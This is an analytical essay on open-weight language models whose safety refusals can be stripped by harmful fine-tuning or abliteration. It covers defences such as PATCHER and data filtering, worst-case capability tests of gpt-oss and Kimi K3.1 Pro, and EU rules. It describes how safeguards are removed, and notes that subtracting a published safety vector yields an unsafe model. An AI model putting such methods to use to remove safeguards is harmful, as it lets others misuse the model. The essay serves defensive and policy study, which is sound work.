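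Delaying the removal of safeguards can be useful if the delay is long enough. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In other researchers' tests, however, the best defences lasted for only several hundred updates. Even several thousand updates might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would deter a casual user but not a determined one. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only aim to make removal burdensome enough.

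The most encouraging recent result comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a method called PATCHER. It simulates a long attack, records the resulting change in the weights, δ, and then trains the model to stay safe both with and without that change:

L_defence = α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe answers, and α sets how much weight the attacked version gets. PATCHER uses the same δ for many updates before simulating a new attack, which keeps the compute needed for long simulated attacks manageable.

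PATCHER resembles TRACE, but in TRACE the provider adds the patch after the customer has fine-tuned the model. With PATCHER, the developer has to finish before any attacker fine-tunes the model, so a real attacker can choose a change unlike any of the simulated ones.

PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data. In the main tests, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, ASR after the attack was 56% with ordinary safety training and 18% with PATCHER for one harmful dataset, 70% and 37% for a second, and 76% and 71% for a third. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on all three, which again suggests that success in one study is weak evidence of durable protection.

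The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, calls this line of work promising but so far difficult to make robust. The PATCHER results fit that description, since they show that a developer can make some attacks much less effective but an attacker can still choose others.

#### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data. An attacker who removes the refusals would then gain less, because the model would lack that knowledge. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences. Filtering does not protect the refusals themselves, and Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for simple tendencies such as refusing. It also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that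 a user supplies.

Rosati and colleagues dispute how durable filtering is. They retested two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using questions about hazardous biology. The filtered model originally learned the answers more slowly. After they rewrote its weights in a way that left its answers unchanged, it reached 69% accuracy on the training questions, the same as the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

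That conclusion goes further than this comparison supports. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, but with three runs each, the difference could be chance. Also, only the filtered model was rewritten into a form that learned faster. A fairer test would compare the fastest-learning form of each model, since an attacker could rewrite either one. The experiment does show that slow relearning in one form of a model cannot establish how much work an attacker would need, because the attacker can change that form before training.

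## What open-weight release decisions and rules can count as a safeguard

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone from removing the model's refusals. Its strongest safeguard against misuse is therefore to decide before release whether to publish the weights and what the published model will be able to do. To make that decision, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without its refusals, which neither a low attack success rate nor a good repair of the safety training shows.

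### Measuring the model without its refusals

Let θ be the weights a developer plans to release, and A the set of changes an attacker could afford to make, such as fine-tuning, editing the weights or adding tools. The quantity that matters is the model's worst-case capability on dangerous tasks:

C*(θ) = max over a in A of capability(a(θ))

Adding a repair to the release does not change C*, because A includes skipping or undoing the repair. A developer can only find a lower bound on C*, because an attacker may use a method the developer did not try.

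A released model's own score can be misleading when it reflects refusals, which an attacker would remove first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 0% on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

In a framework for open-weight releases co-written with the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as for the original model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise recommends testing what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning, and giving auditors full access to the weights so they can try such fine-tuning themselves.

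Developers also ask how much a release would add to what attackers can already download. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the open-weight models already available, the marginal capability is:

C*(θ) − max over j of C*(θⱼ)

A model could be dangerous in absolute terms and still have a marginal capability near zero, because an equally dangerous one is already public.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated C* for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. To do this, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

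The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which, with a little tuning, brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its score on a hard science test. The next step was to train it for two dangerous fields.

For biology, they taught gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public and internal biology questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from school, university and other competitions, and blocked its access to websites with published solutions.

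The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

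Scores on professional hacking challenges rose only slightly after the cybersecurity training, within the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct.

The original gpt-oss never refused any of these cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals for an attacker to remove or a repair to restore. Cybersecurity was one of the two fields OpenAI was most worried about, and refusals gave no protection there even before any tampering.

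OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues add that the release might provide a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

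#### Limits of the assessment

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it probably was, which is the safer direction for an error when estimating how much risk a release adds to that of existing models.

Other limits could have made C* itself too low. The training sets were small and the tools were simple. OpenAI also did not restore the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the pretraining data, although it acknowledges that doing so might have raised the model's scores. A group with specialist data might therefore get more capability out of the same weights than OpenAI did.

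The estimate also reflects the methods of August 2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. Attackers can use better tools and training data as they appear, so C* can rise after release. A developer that finds a model just below its threshold has little margin for its own mistakes or for later progress. Partly for this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

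The marginal test can let small increases in capability add up to a large one. If every developer may exceed the best existing open model by 3 points, ten releases in a row could raise open capability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

The increase since then has not been gradual. In 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, so the evaluators could measure much of its hacking ability without removing any refusals.

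### Comparable assessments in 2026

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar test of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models. The company says refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once weights are public. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliant versions gave no new help in these areas and were comparable to existing open models.

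This seems to be a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but does not mention training them to get better at biology or hacking. It therefore estimated what an attacker gains by removing refusals, while a well-funded attacker might also add skills. The company gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how close the models came to causing concern. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, but the company ran the fine-tuning study itself.

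*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, says that the developers examined an "abliterated" version alongside the ordinary one in every test that assumed a malicious user. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusals directly, without needing harmful training examples. The developers tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they included as a language with less training data. They also gave a cybersecurity company and two Swiss government bodies access to the model. One of the government bodies specialises in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

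Abliteration is cheap enough for small developers to use routinely, and many users already do it. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of abliterated versions appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. But abliteration only removes refusals, so an abliterated model, like Inkling's compliant versions, gives a lower estimate of C* than a model trained in the dangerous field. A developer may not need the more expensive test, which requires that training, if its abliterated model scores well below any level of concern, but it does need the test if the score is close to that level.

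Transformer also objects that developers make these decisions alone, without shared standards. OpenAI wrote the test for gpt-oss and decided what result would be good enough. Outside testers reduce this problem, but the developer still chooses them and can release the model against their advice.

### Leaving dangerous capability out

If C* is too high, a developer can try to lower it by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who then edits the weights to remove the model's refusals does not give it the missing knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning should not supply that knowledge either, since a model cannot learn how to culture a pathogen from recipes or tax questions.

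#### Filtering pretraining data

The main study of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. Most defences added after pretraining fail much sooner, often within a few hundred steps.

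An attacker who has the right documents could still give them to a filtered model through a search tool, without training it further. Filtering helps most against people who do not know which documents they need.

Rosati and colleagues dispute how durable filtering is, but even in their experiment the attacker needed suitable training data to teach the model hazardous biology, whereas removing refusals requires no such data.

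Thinking Machines suggests that filtering training data may suit biology because much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents. Without those documents, general intelligence may not be enough to work out the findings. The company calls this an open research question, because a capable enough model might still work out some of them.

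OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without it, after training both in the same way not to refuse requests. The two models did about equally well on biology, in line with their similar general ability.

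This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Documents often repeat each other, so half of a large dataset may still contain most of its facts, and the two models probably differed in other ways too. But it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant material and then measure the model's capability, instead of assuming that less data means less capability.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

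Moonshot set out to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general coding skill, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

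Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts, which makes the effect unusually easy to measure. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
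| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Results of Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, from Constantin.*

The share of tasks the new model solved was 47.7 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Without the cuts, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so they removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone who switches from Kimi K3 to the released model still gets a far more capable hacking tool.

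On the marginal test, however, the cuts were important because the version without them would have beaten DeepSeek's model, while the released version scored below it. Moonshot could therefore reasonably say that it had met its stated aim, at least on this test. The results look so different on the two measures because the marginal test uses the most dangerous open model as its baseline.

Two things probably limited the effect. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so cuts to the later data would not have removed what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill and the ability to carry out long tasks, both of which Moonshot wanted to keep. Wallace and colleagues found the same connection when specialised hacking data did little to improve a model whose main weaknesses were general.

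The 81% is also the released model's score, not C*. An attacker could train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, and the 90.5% is a rough guide to what that might recover. Full recovery would probably require data and computing power on Moonshot's scale, but partial recovery might take much less. No test of this kind appears in the published accounts of the release, though it would be the natural next step after a cut in capability.

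#### Releasing in stages

A developer that cannot lower C* enough can delay full release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Defenders can use the delay to find and fix weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit.

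Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as one stage of release, between ordinary API access and public weights. Repairing a model's safety training can be a safeguard at this stage if customers cannot download the fine-tuned models, but it stops being one once the developer publishes the weights. A developer that publishes weights because its repaired models performed safely under hosted fine-tuning would be relying on a safeguard that publication removes.

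### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help developers comply. The Act's duties are mandatory, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary.

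The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it probably doesn't cover the models used in most repair experiments, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Signatories accept that they should keep assessing whether their safety measures are effective, and should generally adopt measures that are at least state of the art.

#### Whether a repair would satisfy the code

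The code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in phases, starting with registered API users, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Measure 5.1 of the July 2025 text also appears to call for safety measures that are robust enough against adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer distributes the model.

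The same repair could count as a safeguard in one setting and not in another. A company that hosts a model could present a repair as part of its protection against fine-tuning attacks if it applied the repair to every customer's model and tested it against customers who were trying to defeat it. The testing condition is demanding, since the papers on the best-performing repairs leave such tests to future work.

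For open weights, a repair would not meet this standard, because an attacker can choose not to apply it. The provider would have to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, which researchers do not yet know how to do reliably, limit what the model can do, or argue that the model is safe enough without its refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. That last argument depends on the worst-case assessment, and a repair would not strengthen it.

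#### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who changes a model can become its provider under EU rules and take on a provider's duties. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if they still stand in their original form, a rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

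Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model. Training on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each for five epochs processes 5 million tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and the compute per token is roughly the same in both cases, so one third of the original compute corresponds to about 5 trillion tokens, a million times as many as in this fine-tune.

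This rough test would therefore miss nearly every removal of refusals, accidental or deliberate. Qi and colleagues removed refusals with only ten examples, and abliteration can take even less compute. A regulator could still argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But if the original provider had properly assessed the model without its refusals, the risk it accepted would already include this change.

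Repairing a model's safety training takes far too little compute to make a company the model's provider. If the company had already become the provider through much larger changes, the repair would not end its duties, though it might help the company meet those concerning the safety of its own service.

### Publishing repair tools with the weights

A developer could publish a safety patch, or the code to make one, with its model. The reason to do so is that fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues list the unintended weakening of refusals among the main accident risks of open-weight models, and say that current infrastructure does not deal with it adequately. A small company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may never have heard of the problem. With a tested patch from the developer, it could repair its model in minutes.

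Publishing similar safeguards has fairly broad support. Tse and colleagues argue that filters and guard models, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers, even though anyone with the weights can switch them off. They add that these tools give downstream developers a starting point for their own safety systems. Casper and colleagues also consider such tools very valuable to release with open weights, though trivial to disable. Both groups discuss filters, but their reasoning applies just as well to repairs.

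The developer is also well placed to make the tool because it has the original model, which most weight-based repairs require, and can prepare and test a single patch for thousands of downstream users.

People may mistake a repair tool for protection against misuse. Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm from how often the released model refused, which ignores what attackers do after release. A developer that published a repair could make the same mistake more persuasively by reporting that its model returns to a 0% attack success rate even after harmful fine-tuning. That result would be true, but it would not apply to an attacker who skips the repair. Tse and colleagues warn that even tests designed to measure a safeguard's durability can lead reviewers to overestimate its strength.

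Some tools could also help attackers directly. Anyone who has the original model and a published RESTA safety vector, v = θ_safe − θ_unsafe, can calculate:

θ_safe − v = θ_unsafe

They can get the unsafe copy with one subtraction, without any harmful data or training. This adds little danger for a popular model, since other people will probably have published versions without refusals. But a developer can easily avoid the added danger by publishing a different kind of repair, such as the one-example patch, which is only a harmful request paired with a refusal and so contains no harmful answer.

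Publishing a patch could make it easier to get around the same patch in a fine-tuning service. A customer could test harmful datasets on a downloaded model until they found one whose effects survived the patch, then upload that dataset to the service. A developer who releases an open-weight model and also runs such a service should therefore keep the service's patch private and publish a different one.

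These objections mostly concern how a developer describes the repair tool and which kind it chooses. They are weaker reasons to withhold repairs altogether, because that would deprive honest users of a benefit while barely hindering determined attackers. The developer should publish the repair as a maintenance tool and report how well it works after harmless fine-tuning and how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests. It should not cite the repair as evidence that the weights are safe to release.
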